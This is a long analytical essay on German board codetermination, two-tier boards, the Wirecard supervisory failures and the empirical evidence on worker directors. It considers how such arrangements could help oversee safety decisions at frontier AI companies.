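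Family firms avoid or disregard the codetermination rules more often than average, according to research the Wissenschaftliche Dienste cite, and critics question whether codetermination suits such firms at all. One likely reason is that a family that both owns and manages a business has more to lose. Under parity, family members would need the approval of a board made up half of worker representatives to keep their jobs as managers, even if the casting vote made a refusal unlikely. Employers more generally have complained about the legal, organisational and financial burden of codetermination.

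In 2022 the legal scholar Caspar Behme proposed a compromise that would raise the thresholds but make them harder to avoid. One-third participation would begin at about 1,000 employees and parity at about 5,000, but employees abroad would count towards both thresholds. At present only employees in Germany count. A company with 1,500 employees in Germany and 8,000 elsewhere now has one-third participation at most, but would move to parity.

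### The dispute over EU Inc.

A new European company form could make avoidance easier still. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc., a limited company that founders could set up online under largely uniform rules across the EU. According to the European Parliament's summary, an EU Inc. would follow the employee participation rules of the country where it has its registered office. The company would not need to do business there. Mondaq's *How would the European Commission's draft proposal for the EU Inc affect German employers* explains that a founder could register in a country with few such rules and operate permanently in Germany without worker directors, however large the company became.

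The Commission responds in The Brussels Times' *EU proposes single corporate structure to cut red tape for businesses* that the safeguards of the country of registration would apply in full. The German employers' confederation (BDA) makes the same point in *Promoting European Entrepreneurship Instead of Creating New Labour Law Rules* (2026), saying that an EU Inc. would always be subject to one member state's rules. It also argues that existing EU procedures would protect workers in cross-border conversions and mergers. The German government suggested taking account of how many employees a company has in other member states, but the BDA rejects this as complicated and a burden on growing companies.

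This defence is accurate but does not really answer the objection that founders could choose the country. Many European countries do not generally require employee seats, so founders would have plenty of choice. The protection for conversions would not help workers in a company founded as an EU Inc. Social Europe's *EU Inc. Trades Worker Rights for Silicon Valley Fantasy* also objects that the proposal offers employees share plans with no guaranteed voting rights instead of real participation. Sick (2026), in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern*, expects EU Inc. to add another large loophole to the one the SE already provides.

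In January 2026, before the Commission published its proposal, the European Parliament called for strong safeguards and warned that companies might use the new company form to get around national protections, according to a draft report by Repasi, a German member of the Parliament. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that within a week the plan had stalled in the Parliament over workers' rights. Unions wanted the loopholes closed, and lawmakers could not agree how, according to Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026).

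### Dutch nominees and Nordic minorities

Dutch law gives employees influence over who supervises the company without putting employees on the board. The main rules apply to companies that for three years have had a works council, at least €16 million in equity and at least 100 employees in the Netherlands. The works council can recommend candidates for any seat on the supervisory board. For a third of the seats, the board must nominate the person the council recommends unless it objects that the candidate is unsuitable or would leave the board badly composed. A court in Amsterdam settles disputes. Shareholders make the final appointment and can reject a nominee.

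Because Dutch nominees cannot be employees of the company, they have no job or promotion there to lose, but they also lack a German worker director's daily knowledge of the business. At an AI company, the Dutch system would suit workers who wanted an outside safety expert on the board, and the German system those who wanted a colleague who had seen the test results.

The Nordic countries put workers on the boards of much smaller companies but keep them in the minority. In Sweden, unions can appoint two directors once a company has 25 employees, and three if it has at least 1,000 employees and operates in several industries. These directors may not take part in decisions about collective bargaining or industrial action, because their loyalties would conflict. In Denmark, employees can claim seats in companies with 35 or more employees, and they elect half as many directors as shareholders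 do, or a third of the board. In Norway, employees can ask for one seat in companies with more than 30 employees and up to a third of the seats in companies with more than 50.

A start-up with 60 people would therefore be large enough for worker directors in all three Nordic countries, but it would need more than eight times as many employees before the German one-third law normally applied. This difference matters for companies that become important before they become large. Nordic worker directors could not block a decision by themselves, but they would be on the board while the company was still small enough to change how it works.

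## Does separating supervisors from managers improve oversight or cut off information?

Members of a German supervisory board can vote only on what they hear about, and they hear most of it from the managers they supervise. Separating the two groups should make supervisors stricter, because they are not judging decisions they helped to make, but it may also make managers less willing to talk to them.

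### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

The best-known model of this trade-off comes from Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board in their model both advises the chief executive and monitors them. The chief executive knows things about the company that the directors don't, and must decide whether to share them. In outline, events run as follows:

1. Shareholders choose a board, which may be friendly to management or independent of it.
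2. The chief executive decides whether to tell the board what they know.
3. An informed board gives better advice, but it also monitors more closely.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board can overrule the chief executive. Otherwise the chief executive's plan goes ahead.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best one for shareholders. A chief executive considers the risk of being overruled before deciding what to tell the board. An independent board monitors more strictly, which raises that risk, and past some point the chief executive stops sharing information. The board then knows too little to advise or monitor well.

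A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the chief executive discloses a problem when

value of advice > chance of intervention × cost of intervention to the chief executive

A chief executive with a favourite project might gain €100,000 from the board's good advice, say through a larger bonus, but lose €500,000 if the board stopped the project. The board would not intervene if it were told nothing about the project.

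| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board intervenes if told | 10% | 40% |
| Expected cost of telling it | €50,000 | €200,000 |
| Value of its advice | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Does the chief executive tell it? | Yes | No |
| How often the board actually intervenes | 10% of the time | Never |

If the chance that the board intervenes is above the break-even point of 20%, the board gets no information from managers and so stops fewer bad projects than the friendly board does.

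Two boards can divide the work of advising and monitoring. If the chief executive gets advice from colleagues on the management board and the supervisory board only monitors, making the supervisory board more independent does not reduce the advice the company gets. On a one-tier board, which does both jobs, the same change can reduce it.

That is an argument for two tiers, but it leaves the supervisors responsible for getting information. A chief executive who gets no useful advice from the supervisory board has no reason to volunteer bad news to it, so the board has to rely on compulsory reports and its own investigations. German supervisory boards are also less separate from management than the model's because they advise on strategy too, which brings back some of the original trade-off. Adams (2009) surveyed a large number of directors and found that they varied in how they saw their roles.

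A chief executive probably has more incentive to keep quiet about a dangerous product than about an ordinary business decision. A chief executive planning an acquisition may well want advice from directors who have bought companies before. In the example of the delayed AI model, the chief executive already has a safety team that understands the fault better than any director would, so the board's advice is worth little, and its intervention would cost the company $400 million in profit. Under the theoretical model, a chief executive would keep this kind of news from a strict board.

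### What French companies chose

French law has let companies choose between one board and two since 1966, which makes France a good place to see whether companies behave as the model predicts. Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, found that companies with severe "asymmetric information", where insiders know far more than outsiders, tended to have one board. Companies whose insiders had more scope to extract private benefits tended to have two. (An example of a private benefit would be selling a company building cheaply to the chief executive's brother.)

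This fits the model fairly well. Companies choose the arrangement that encourages the chief executive to share information when the board badly needs it, and closer supervision when the main worry is self-dealing. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, adds that companies that financial markets and institutions already monitored well were less likely to have a second board. Presumably they had less need of one.

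Belot and colleagues also found that poor results increased the chance that the chief executive would leave by more at companies with two boards than at those with one. They take this as a sign of greater monitoring.

The finding is encouraging, but the companies chose their own board structures, so it is hard to isolate the boards' effect. An owner who distrusts managers might set up a supervisory board and also insist on replacing any chief executive who misses targets. The same owner might have done so through a one-tier board. In a comparison of the two kinds of company, the supervisory board would then appear to cause dismissals that resulted from the owner's distrust. The comparison could also understate the board's effect, if companies adopt a second board because their managers are unusually hard to remove. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure.

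The French evidence on dismissals is also hard to apply to safety. It concerns how boards act on financial results, which reach every board whatever its structure. A board that reacts firmly to bad results may still know nothing about a fault that has not yet cost the company money. The evidence is therefore much less relevant to whether separating supervisors from managers keeps other information from the board.

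If a frontier AI company followed the French pattern, it would probably choose a single board, since few outsiders can judge its models. That might suit its shareholders, but it is less clearly right for the people a reckless release could harm. They would want the chief executive to share information with the board, but they would also want the board to act on it.

### Comparisons outside France

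Other studies have not settled which structure works better. Gelter and Siems (2026), in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe*, review several of them:

- Jungmann (2006) found no significant difference in financial performance between companies with the German and British systems.
- Hornuf and colleagues (2019) found none between European companies (SEs) that had chosen one tier and those that had chosen two.
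- Sayari and Marcum (2022) found that companies with one-tier boards usually had a higher Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets.
- Fard and Chung (2024) found that one-tier boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and raise their pay.

The last two results are compatible. One-tier boards might make companies more valuable and also overpay their chief executives. Or successful companies, which can afford higher pay for their chief executives, might prefer one-tier boards.

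Comparing Germany with Britain avoids the problem of companies choosing their own board structure, because German stock corporations must have two boards. But the two countries also differ in their banks, courts, unions and share ownership, and any of these differences could hide an effect of board structure or be mistaken for one.

Gelter and Siems tried to reduce the selection problem in an earlier paper, *Elective corporate governance* (2024). They used propensity score matching to compare companies that chose two tiers with companies that looked equally likely to do so but did not. The companies came from nine countries and were older than the laws that gave them a choice. They found few significant differences between the two groups in measures such as revenue, cash and debt. Matching cannot account for traits missing from the data, such as a domineering founder, but a study like this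 should have had a decent chance of detecting a large effect on ordinary finances.

Gelter and Siems's 2026 paper examines which companies choose which board structure. Across 147,000 companies in 14 countries, the choice was associated with a company's shareholders, its directors and its type of business. Gelter and Siems say they cannot prove what causes the choice, but their results confirm that the two groups of companies differ from the start, which makes simple comparisons between them unreliable.

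They also cite studies suggesting that some companies use a second board to reduce the influence of women or employee representatives. A seat on a supervisory board usually carries less influence than one on a board that takes part in management. An AI company could likewise give its safety experts impressive titles on a supervisory board while making the real decisions elsewhere.

None of these studies measures whether boards learn of hidden dangers in time. The best evidence on that question comes from individual failures, where witnesses can describe who knew what.

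### What Wirecard's supervisory board was told

Wirecard had the separate boards that German law requires. The company collapsed in 2020 after executives admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported assets had probably never existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *German ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021). A parliamentary inquiry heard from about 100 witnesses, including two former members of the supervisory board.

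Tina Kleingarn, a finance specialist, joined Wirecard's board in June 2016, when it grew from three members to five. In testimony recorded in the Bundestag transcript *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung* (2020), she said that before joining, she had asked the chair about a published report that made serious allegations against the company. He assured her that the allegations were baseless and that the auditor had looked into them.

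That November Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, presented the third-party acquiring (TPA) business, in which partner companies processed payments. Board members asked questions and received answers. The inquiry later treated TPA as central to the fraud. A member of parliament told Kleingarn that investigators had since found large swings in the business. Kleingarn said she had not known of any, and that as far as she remembered nobody had mentioned them at the meeting.

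When Wirecard wanted to buy a company, the supervisory board got a summary that Kleingarn said was often "too thin". Members emailed their questions to the chair, who passed them on to the person responsible at the company, and a conference call followed. Kleingarn could not recall the board refusing any acquisition while she was there.

Requests to guarantee loans were worse. Three arrived within a few months, the first in late December 2016, when the board was urged to approve it before the end of the year. Kleingarn had spent years lending money to companies and asked the usual questions about who the borrower was, what secured the loan and how it would be repaid. The answers came late and incomplete, and each one raised new questions. She voted against because she never felt she understood what she was being asked to approve.

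Around March 2017, she told the chief executive, Markus Braun, that the board needed better information, and proposed a minimum standard for future requests. Braun agreed and asked her not to overburden the organisation, but the results disappointed her.

During the audit of the 2016 accounts, the chair regularly asked both the finance chief and the auditor, EY, whether everything was on track, and both said it was. Kleingarn pressed for a meeting with EY before the board approved the accounts. There the auditors revealed that they might not be able to give a clean opinion, because so much material from the company was still missing.

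Kleingarn argued several times for an audit committee, a smaller group that would deal with the finance staff and the auditor in detail, but could not get one. She announced her resignation in September 2017. In her letter to the other members, she said that the managers acted too independently and treated supervision as a burden, and warned that "sooner or later these shortcomings will take their revenge". She saw clearly that the board lacked information, but she told the inquiry that even then she had not imagined that anyone was committing fraud.

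Members' duty of secrecy continues after they leave, and Kleingarn could describe the meetings in 2020 only after a release from it.

### The committee that had never met

Thomas Eichelmann joined the supervisory board in June 2019 and became chair of its audit committee, which Wirecard had set up after Kleingarn left. He had prepared by reading three analysts' reports, all favourable, and the 2018 annual report, which had a clean audit opinion. According to the Bundestag (2021) transcript, when he asked for the committee's old minutes, the head of the legal department first told him that there were none, then explained that the committee had never met.

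In September of the year before Wirecard collapsed, he went through EY's list of unresolved points from the 2018 audit. The list seemed long to him, and some points had already come up in the 2017 audit. He also learned that the supervisory board had received some documents for the 2018 accounts only at the meeting that dealt with them.

Former board members have an interest in blaming managers for withholding information, particularly where courts might later ask whether the board was careful enough. But parts of their testimony embarrass the board. The supervisory board could have set up an audit committee without the managers' permission, and Kleingarn wished that her colleagues had been more willing to face conflict. The board also did not fully use its legal powers to get information, which under section 111 included inspecting the books and sending in its own experts to trace the loans.

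Braun told the inquiry that the supervisory board and the auditors had evidently been victims of massive deception, which would partly excuse both. Such deception works best on people who get all their evidence from one place, and the auditor often failed to provide the second source it was supposed to be. A special investigator for parliament found that the audit of the 2016 accounts had raised some 20 issues, and that EY signed off based on late answers from Wirecard's board without documentary proof, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* adds that EY failed to scrutinise the Asian operations at the heart of the fraud. EY says it was itself the victim of an elaborate fraud.

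The supervisory board was reassured by the auditor, which had itself been reassured by the company. If an auditor only repeats what the company told it, it does not give the board an independent source of information.

### What the 2021 reform changed

Parliament responded with the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity (FISG). From January 2022, it required public-interest entities to have audit committees (CMS, 2021). Public-interest entities are banks, insurers and companies whose securities trade on a regulated market. KPMG's *The new Financial Market Integrity Reinforcement Law* notes that each committee needs at least two financial experts, one in accounting and one in auditing.

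If a supervisory board has only three members, the whole board counts as the audit committee, so Wirecard's board before 2016 would have met the requirement for a committee without changing anything. The requirement also would not have helped much in early 2019, when Wirecard had an audit committee that did not meet.

The reform also gave committee members the right to question department heads through the committee's chair. Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* lists risk management, internal audit and compliance as examples of such departments. Rödl & Partner's *The long shadow of Wirecard* (2021) explains that members previously had to ask the management board for this information. The management board still learns of each request.

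Some companies already worked this way. The chair of the audit committee at METRO, a German wholesaler, held individual discussions with department heads during the 2020/21 financial year, according to METRO's *Report of the Audit Committee*. For companies like METRO, the reform mostly established a right to do what they were already doing well. It matters more at companies whose managers dislike being supervised, but department heads there also have the most reason to be careful about what they tell a board.

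### Would direct access have helped?

If Kleingarn had had this right in early 2017 and had wanted to ask the head of risk management about the loan guarantees, her question would have gone through the committee's chair. At Wirecard that would probably have been the chair of the whole board, who later held both posts. In Kleingarn's view, the board's chair had a close and trusting relationship with the chief executive and the finance chief. The managers would then have learned of the question, and the head of risk management would have had to answer knowing this.

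Kleingarn had already met many of the managers one level below the board. She asked for introductions when she joined, and the company willingly arranged them over about six months. She learned a good deal about the company's weaknesses from these conversations, including that many of the managers had risen through the ranks since its early days, but she heard no hint of fraud. Some department heads may not have known of anything wrong, and those who did would have had reason to fear losing their jobs if they spoke up.

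Direct access would still have helped, because Kleingarn could have compared the staff's answer with the management board's, and her colleagues would have found a contradiction hard to ignore. The rule that every committee member sees the answer would also have made it harder for the chair to withhold it.

A second channel can also change what the chief executive says, as an extension of the earlier illustration shows. If the board is likely to discover the problem anyway, keeping quiet saves the chief executive less. The condition for disclosing becomes:

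value of advice > (1 − chance that the board finds out anyway) × chance of intervention × cost of intervention

With the strict board, the last two terms multiply to €200,000, and the advice is still worth €100,000. The chief executive will therefore speak up once the board has a better than even chance of finding out anyway. If the board also dismisses people for concealing things, a smaller chance would be enough. The strict board then gets its information and intervenes 40% of the time, four times as often as the friendly one. So a good second channel can remove much of the case for a friendly board.

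Whether the channel is good enough depends on how independent the sources are. Suppose three department heads know about the problem, and each has a 30% chance of telling the board when asked. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is enough to make the chief executive disclose. If all three follow the chief executive's lead, they speak or stay silent together, so the chance is only 30% and the chief executive doesn't disclose. The German reform gives boards access to the department heads, but the management board still controls the department heads' careers.

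Access to department heads doesn't fully solve the problem, because a chief executive who knows that the board may question the head of compliance can withhold information from that person too. This is harder than withholding it from the board, since department heads need information to do their jobs, but it is possible, especially when the suspicious business is on another continent.

An AI company may have an advantage here over a payments company. Wirecard's board needed to know whether money existed in distant accounts, and its department heads may have seen only the paperwork. The staff who test an AI model for dangerous abilities produce the results themselves, so a chief executive cannot easily hide the results from them. The board could also have outsiders repeat the tests. This advantage would shrink if managers restricted who could see the results or decided which tests to run.

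A frontier AI company that wanted its supervisory board to hear directly from safety staff would have to go further than German law. The heads of risk, audit and compliance may never see a model's test results, and it is not clear that the committee may question the head of safety testing. The company's rules could explicitly allow this, and could require the supervisory board's consent before managers dismissed the head of safety testing or cut their pay. The rules could also require that person to report serious results to the whole supervisory board unprompted, since members may not know there is anything to ask about. Banks have had to give their risk and compliance staff some protections of this kind. Worker directors may also hear of a danger from colleagues whom a committee would not think to question.

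These protections could also leave supervisors with less information. If test results went straight to people who could stop a release, managers might commission fewer tests or ask for blander reports, and safety staff might stop writing down half-formed worries. A board can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which tests must take place before a release, but it would need to know enough about AI to choose them.

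## What do worker directors change in a company?

Worker directors could give a supervisory board information that managers have not filtered, but economists have mostly studied whether worker directors damage companies by taking too much for employees.

### The hold-up prediction

In 1979, three years after Germany passed its parity law, Jensen and Meckling, who developed the theory of agency costs, predicted that workers with power over a company would begin "eating it up" by turning its assets into consumption. The company would then find it hard to raise capital, and the country would end up with less capital, more unemployment and lower incomes for the workers themselves. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) lists this prediction among the main arguments for leaving control to shareholders.

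Economists call the mechanism hold-up. Suppose investors are considering a €10 million factory that would earn €12 million after paying normal wages. Once they have built it, they can only get their money back by running it, so worker directors can press for part of the €12 million in higher pay. The investors will build only if

(1 − workers' share) × €12 million > €10 million

Investors will therefore build only if they expect workers to take less than a sixth of the €12 million. If they expect workers to take a quarter, they will get back only €9 million, so they won't build. The workers then get nothing, when even a tenth of the €12 million would have left them better off. The workers could promise to take only a tenth, but investors have little reason to believe them, because the workers will be tempted to ask for more once the money is spent.

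Jensen and Meckling also argued that worker seats must be inefficient because companies so rarely create them voluntarily. Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring or payroll maximization?*, note that voluntary seats are still rare. Their rarity is fairly weak evidence of inefficiency, because shareholders usually make the choice, and they might refuse a change that cost them €1 million even if employees valued it at €3 million. Employees could in principle pay for the seats by accepting lower wages, but both sides would have to trust that the deal would hold.

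If the hold-up prediction is right, companies with worker directors should pay more and invest less than similar companies without them.

### The German reform of 1994

It is hard to measure the effect of worker directors by comparing German companies, because the law requires large companies to have more worker directors, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. A 1994 reform gave economists a better comparison.

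From 1952, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board seats even if they had few employees, with an exception for small family-owned companies. In 1994, parliament dropped this rule for corporations with 500 or fewer employees founded on or after 10 August. Older corporations of that size must still have worker directors unless they are family-owned.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. The reform came from a last-minute political compromise, and they found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to escape the rule. As a further check, they looked at private limited companies (GmbHs) founded in the same periods, whose rules did not change:

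effect of worker directors = (older − younger stock corporations) − (older − younger GmbHs)

For example, if older stock corporations paid 3% more than younger ones and older GmbHs paid 2% more than younger GmbHs, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. Subtracting the GmbH gap removes differences due to a company's age or to the economy in the year it was founded.

After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, Jäger and colleagues estimated that worker directors raised wages by 0.4% to 2.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. With their simple comparison, they could rule out effects above 4% on adjusted wages, but only those above 8% on raw wages. By comparison, typical estimates of the union pay advantage in the United States are 10% to 20%, according to Jäger and Schoefer.

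Workers did not take a larger share of the company's gains when the board included worker directors. When output per worker was 10% higher, wages were about 0.7% higher, with or without worker directors.

The results on investment contradict the prediction more directly. Companies with worker directors had more fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, both in total and per worker. Their output per worker was 2% to 8% higher. These figures rule out the possibility that hold-up hid a wage effect by shrinking the company, so that workers got a larger share of a smaller total.

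The experiment tested a mild form of codetermination in small companies. Fewer than 10% of the companies ever passed 500 employees. Shareholders held two-thirds of the board seats and could always outvote the workers, who would have struggled to drain the company's assets.

The evidence on stronger arrangements is thinner. *What Does Codetermination Do?* describes Svejnar's (1981) study of the 1951 coal and steel law, which found that wages rose by 5% to 6% in iron and steel but not in mining. Kim, Maug and Schneider found that employees under the 1976 parity law earned 3.3% less than those in companies with one-third representation, but were safer from layoffs in downturns. They interpret this as a kind of insurance, in which workers give up some pay for job security. Neither result looks much like workers enriching themselves at the company's expense, though both studies have weaker designs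 than the 1994 comparison.

### Finland and France

Finland introduced worker representation late enough for researchers to have good data on individual companies. From 1991, employees of companies with at least 150 workers had a right to representation, but they and the company could negotiate its form. They most often agreed on an advisory council. If talks failed, employees could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or in the management group, and the company chose which. These representatives had no say in appointing, dismissing or paying managers.

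*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had more than 150 employees before the law with those that had fewer, following both groups before and after it took effect. Output per worker rose by about 7% more in the larger companies, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1% to 14%. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other non-work fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, during a deep recession. Wages rose slightly, and the effect on profit margins was close to zero.

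Harju and colleagues attribute the gain to better communication, since the Finnish law gave workers very little authority. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that employees know useful things that managers don't hear through ordinary channels. But managers have good reason to welcome information that raises output, and they may be less receptive to a warning that would delay a profitable product. The Finnish results don't show how managers respond to such warnings.

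France is a harder test because its unions and employers get on badly. A 2015 law extended compulsory employee directors from companies with at least 5,000 employees in France to those with at least 1,000. Boards needed one such director, or two if they had 12 or more members. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compares companies just above and below the new threshold, before and after the reform. Comparing them only afterwards would have been misleading because an older rule on collective dismissals also applies from 1,000 employees.

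Most of Mina and colleagues' estimates show no clear effect on wages. The share of employees on fixed-term contracts fell by one to two percentage points in most versions of the analysis, which suggests that jobs became more secure. They found weaker evidence that fewer employees left. They found no harm to productivity, profits or investment, and a few estimates were positive. They classified companies by size rather than by whether they had an employee director, so the true effect of having one could be larger if some companies ignored the law.

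### Whole countries

Studies of individual companies could miss changes that happen across an economy. For example, one company might not raise wages for fear that investors would move to its competitors, but a law that covered all of them would remove that fear. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer therefore examined ten reforms in 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019. Some concerned board seats, and others workplace bodies such as works councils.

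For each reform, the researchers built a "synthetic" country to show what might have happened without it. For Finland's 1978 reform, they used a weighted average of countries that had made no such change between 1968 and 1988. They chose the weights so that the average matched Finland as closely as possible on growth, wages, productivity and investment in the ten years before the reform. They then checked whether the real and synthetic Finlands diverged after 1978.

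Across the ten reforms, Jäger and colleagues found no clear effect on wage growth, productivity, investment, economic growth, inequality or strikes. Union membership may have risen slightly after seven or eight years. The estimates are imprecise, and most of the reforms extended existing rights rather than creating new ones. The study would probably have detected an economic collapse of the kind Jensen and Meckling feared, but it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

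### Why the effects are small

*What Does Codetermination Do?* offers three explanations. The first is that workers get little power. Fewer than 5% of Finnish worker representatives thought they could affect strategic decisions, and managing directors in Sweden reported that worker directors hardly took part in strategic discussions. Representatives in several countries said managers had already made such decisions before bringing them to the representatives. The representatives had more influence over working conditions, such as hours and safety.

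The second explanation is that European managers already consult workers informally. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers in companies without formal representation said employees had been directly involved in the latest important decision. In companies with formal representation, 60% said representatives had been involved. The third explanation is that unions, collective bargaining and labour law already do much of what worker directors might do.

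The first explanation, limited power, is the most convincing. Jäger and colleagues call the third the most speculative, because worker directors do not seem to have larger effects where collective bargaining is weaker. The French results count somewhat against the second, since French managers and workers cooperate much less and the effects there were still small. Limited power also fits managers' opinions. Among German companies with one-third representation, 57% called codetermination an advantage and 19% a disadvantage. Among those with parity, 34% called it an advantage and 38% a disadvantage.

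### The dispute over share value

Research on share prices is less favourable to worker directors. Gorton and Schmid (2004) compared German companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold and found that the stock market valued those with parity boards much less highly than those with one-third representation.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer point out that if parity cost shareholders that much, many companies should stop growing just short of 2,000 employees, as French companies do at thresholds that bring expensive regulation. Several studies have looked for a cluster of German companies below that threshold and found none. But companies that avoid parity by converting to a European company (SE) can keep growing without creating a cluster, which weakens the evidence that parity costs shareholders little.

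Unlike Gorton and Schmid, Fauver and Fuerst (2006) found that worker directors can raise a company's market value. They argued that these directors bring first-hand knowledge of operations, which is most useful where different parts of a business have to coordinate closely. For example, when a factory is behind schedule, a director who works there may be able to tell the shareholder representatives that a supplier keeps sending the wrong part.

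Scholz (2026), in *Aktionärsinteressen und Beschäftigteninteressen*, concludes that researchers still disagree about how worker directors affect market value, and lists two later studies that support Gorton and Schmid's finding. Scholz adds that companies with worker directors pay steadier dividends, which long-term investors may like. The dividends could be steadier because such companies are older and better established, rather than because of the worker directors.

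Even a proven fall in share value would be weak evidence about the quality of oversight. A board would lower share value by choosing the safer course in the example of the delayed AI model, but also by keeping employees who have nothing to do.

### Counting the studies

Scholz and Armeli's *Ökonomische Effekte der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (2026), published by the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, reviews 63 quantitative studies of board-level codetermination. It classes 33% as finding positive effects, 33% as neutral, 14% as mixed and 19% as negative. A breakdown in the foundation's *Mitbestimmung* shows that the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

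| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive | Negative | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and innovation | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Productivity and profitability | 15 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Stock market valuation | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| All 63 studies | 63 | 21 | 12 | 30 |

A count like this ignores the size of each effect and gives a natural experiment the same weight as a simple comparison of large and small companies. Several studies may also have used data on the same few hundred listed companies, in which case they are not really separate evidence. Journals may prefer to publish striking results over dull ones. In an earlier count of 30 studies, Conchon (2011) found ten positive, eleven neutral and nine negative.

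Scholz and Armeli say that newer studies tend to find greater benefits, partly because methods have improved. The best-designed recent studies find some gains in productivity and job security, but effects on wages close to zero. The count of studies is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that research has shown codetermination to be ruinous.

### Accounts and taxes

For oversight, it matters more whether worker directors check what managers do. Gleason and colleagues tested this in areas where employees' interests sometimes conflict with a director's duty to monitor.

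One area was "real earnings management", in which managers change how the business runs to improve the accounts. Suppose a factory has €10 million in fixed costs and sells 100,000 machines a year. If it makes 100,000, each machine carries €100 of fixed costs. If it makes 125,000, each carries €80, so the cost of the machines sold falls by €2 million and reported profit rises by the same amount. The remaining €2 million of fixed costs is recorded in the value of the 25,000 unsold machines. This misleads shareholders, who may bear the loss if the company later writes off the stock, but it gives employees more work.

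Managers can also raise reported profit by cutting administrative spending, which threatens jobs. Gleason and colleagues expected worker directors to object mainly to these cuts, whereas a director who cared only about honest accounts would object to both methods. Their results largely support this expectation.

| Practice | What it means for employees | Pattern in companies with worker directors |
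|---|---|---|
| Cutting administrative spending to raise profit | Jobs and pay at risk | Less of it among the companies that cut most |
| Overproducing to raise profit | More work | No less of it among the worst offenders, and higher production among companies that did little of it |
| Tax planning where jobs are unlikely to move abroad | Little direct effect | Fewer companies at either extreme, too aggressive or too timid |
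| Tax planning where jobs could easily move abroad | Jobs at risk | Less aggressive planning, but no push for more from timid companies |

They also confirmed earlier findings that worker directors limit extreme accounting estimates, which are another way to distort profit. Worker directors therefore seem able to monitor fairly technical matters well, as long as doing so does not take work away from their colleagues.

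This evidence is stronger than a plain correlation but weaker than a natural experiment. Gleason and colleagues compared listed German companies above and below the 500-employee threshold for worker directors from 2009 to 2015, all with fewer than 1,000 domestic employees. The two groups were similar in size, and the patterns appeared only at the real legal threshold. But no reform assigned companies to one group or the other, and the groups may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

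The finding on overproduction is the most worrying for mission oversight, because a dangerous product can also bring work and bonuses to the employees who make it. Their interests would then favour releasing it. If the product endangered the employees themselves, the case would be more like the spending cuts, and worker directors might well try to stop the release.

### Executive pay

Managers' pay is a good test of independence because managers care about it a great deal and the supervisory board sets it. The strongest evidence comes from a 2009 German law that moved decisions on managers' pay from committees to the full supervisory board, which gave worker directors more influence in companies with parity. Lin, Schmid and Sun (2026), in *Employee Representation and the Manager-to-Worker Pay Ratio*, found that managers' pay then rose relative to workers' pay, with no matching change in the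 company's performance or in how often managers left.

Lin and colleagues used a change in the law and found the same result in matched samples, so they can reasonably claim to have identified a cause. One possible explanation is a bargain in which worker directors approve generous pay and managers protect jobs in return. That might suit both sides, but it would make worker directors less willing to challenge managers on other issues.

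Codetermination may affect the structure of chief executives' pay. Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich conclude in *Codetermination and CEO compensation* (2026) that it gives chief executives longer-term incentives. They studied 111 listed German companies from 2015 to 2022, according to Böckler Impuls' *Weniger kurzsichtig dank Mitbestimmung* (2026). They measured codetermination by the workers' share of seats on the board and on its pay committee, and by whether the deputy chair came from the workers' side.

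More codetermination was associated with more performance-related pay, especially bonuses paid only after several years. Some versions of the analysis also showed less use of stock options. A chief executive with options gains if a gamble raises the share price, but the options' value cannot fall below zero if it fails. A deferred bonus gives more reason for care, because problems may emerge before the company pays it.

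Bigus and colleagues controlled for company size, industry and the chief executive's qualifications, but their results are correlations. Large, established companies may prefer deferred bonuses for reasons unrelated to their worker directors. The findings of Bigus and colleagues are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, since worker directors could favour pay that is both higher and deferred for longer.

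Deferring bonuses also has limits as a safeguard for the public. If a product harmed outsiders but never cost the company money, the chief executive would still collect a bonus based on profit.

### Risk-taking

Worker directors can be expected to be cautious because most employees have only one job, while an investor can own shares in 50 companies and absorb the loss if one fails. Scholz cites a 2021 study by Garel and Petit-Romec which found that companies with worker directors were less willing to take risks than those whose supervisory boards represented only shareholders.

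*Starke Mitbestimmung* (Rapp and Wolff, 2019), also published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, found that companies with worker directors came through the 2008 financial crisis better and recovered faster than other companies. They dismissed fewer employees and maintained higher spending on research and equipment. This too is a correlation. Scholz describes companies with strong codetermination as typically well established, and such companies might have coped better with any kind of board.

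Even if worker directors make companies more cautious, they have the most reason to be cautious about risks to jobs. Suppose two projects each have a 1% chance of failing badly. The first failure would bankrupt the company. The second would do ten times as much damage, but nearly all of it to strangers who could never prove who was responsible. Employees have a strong reason to fear the first but, conscience aside, little reason to fear the second.

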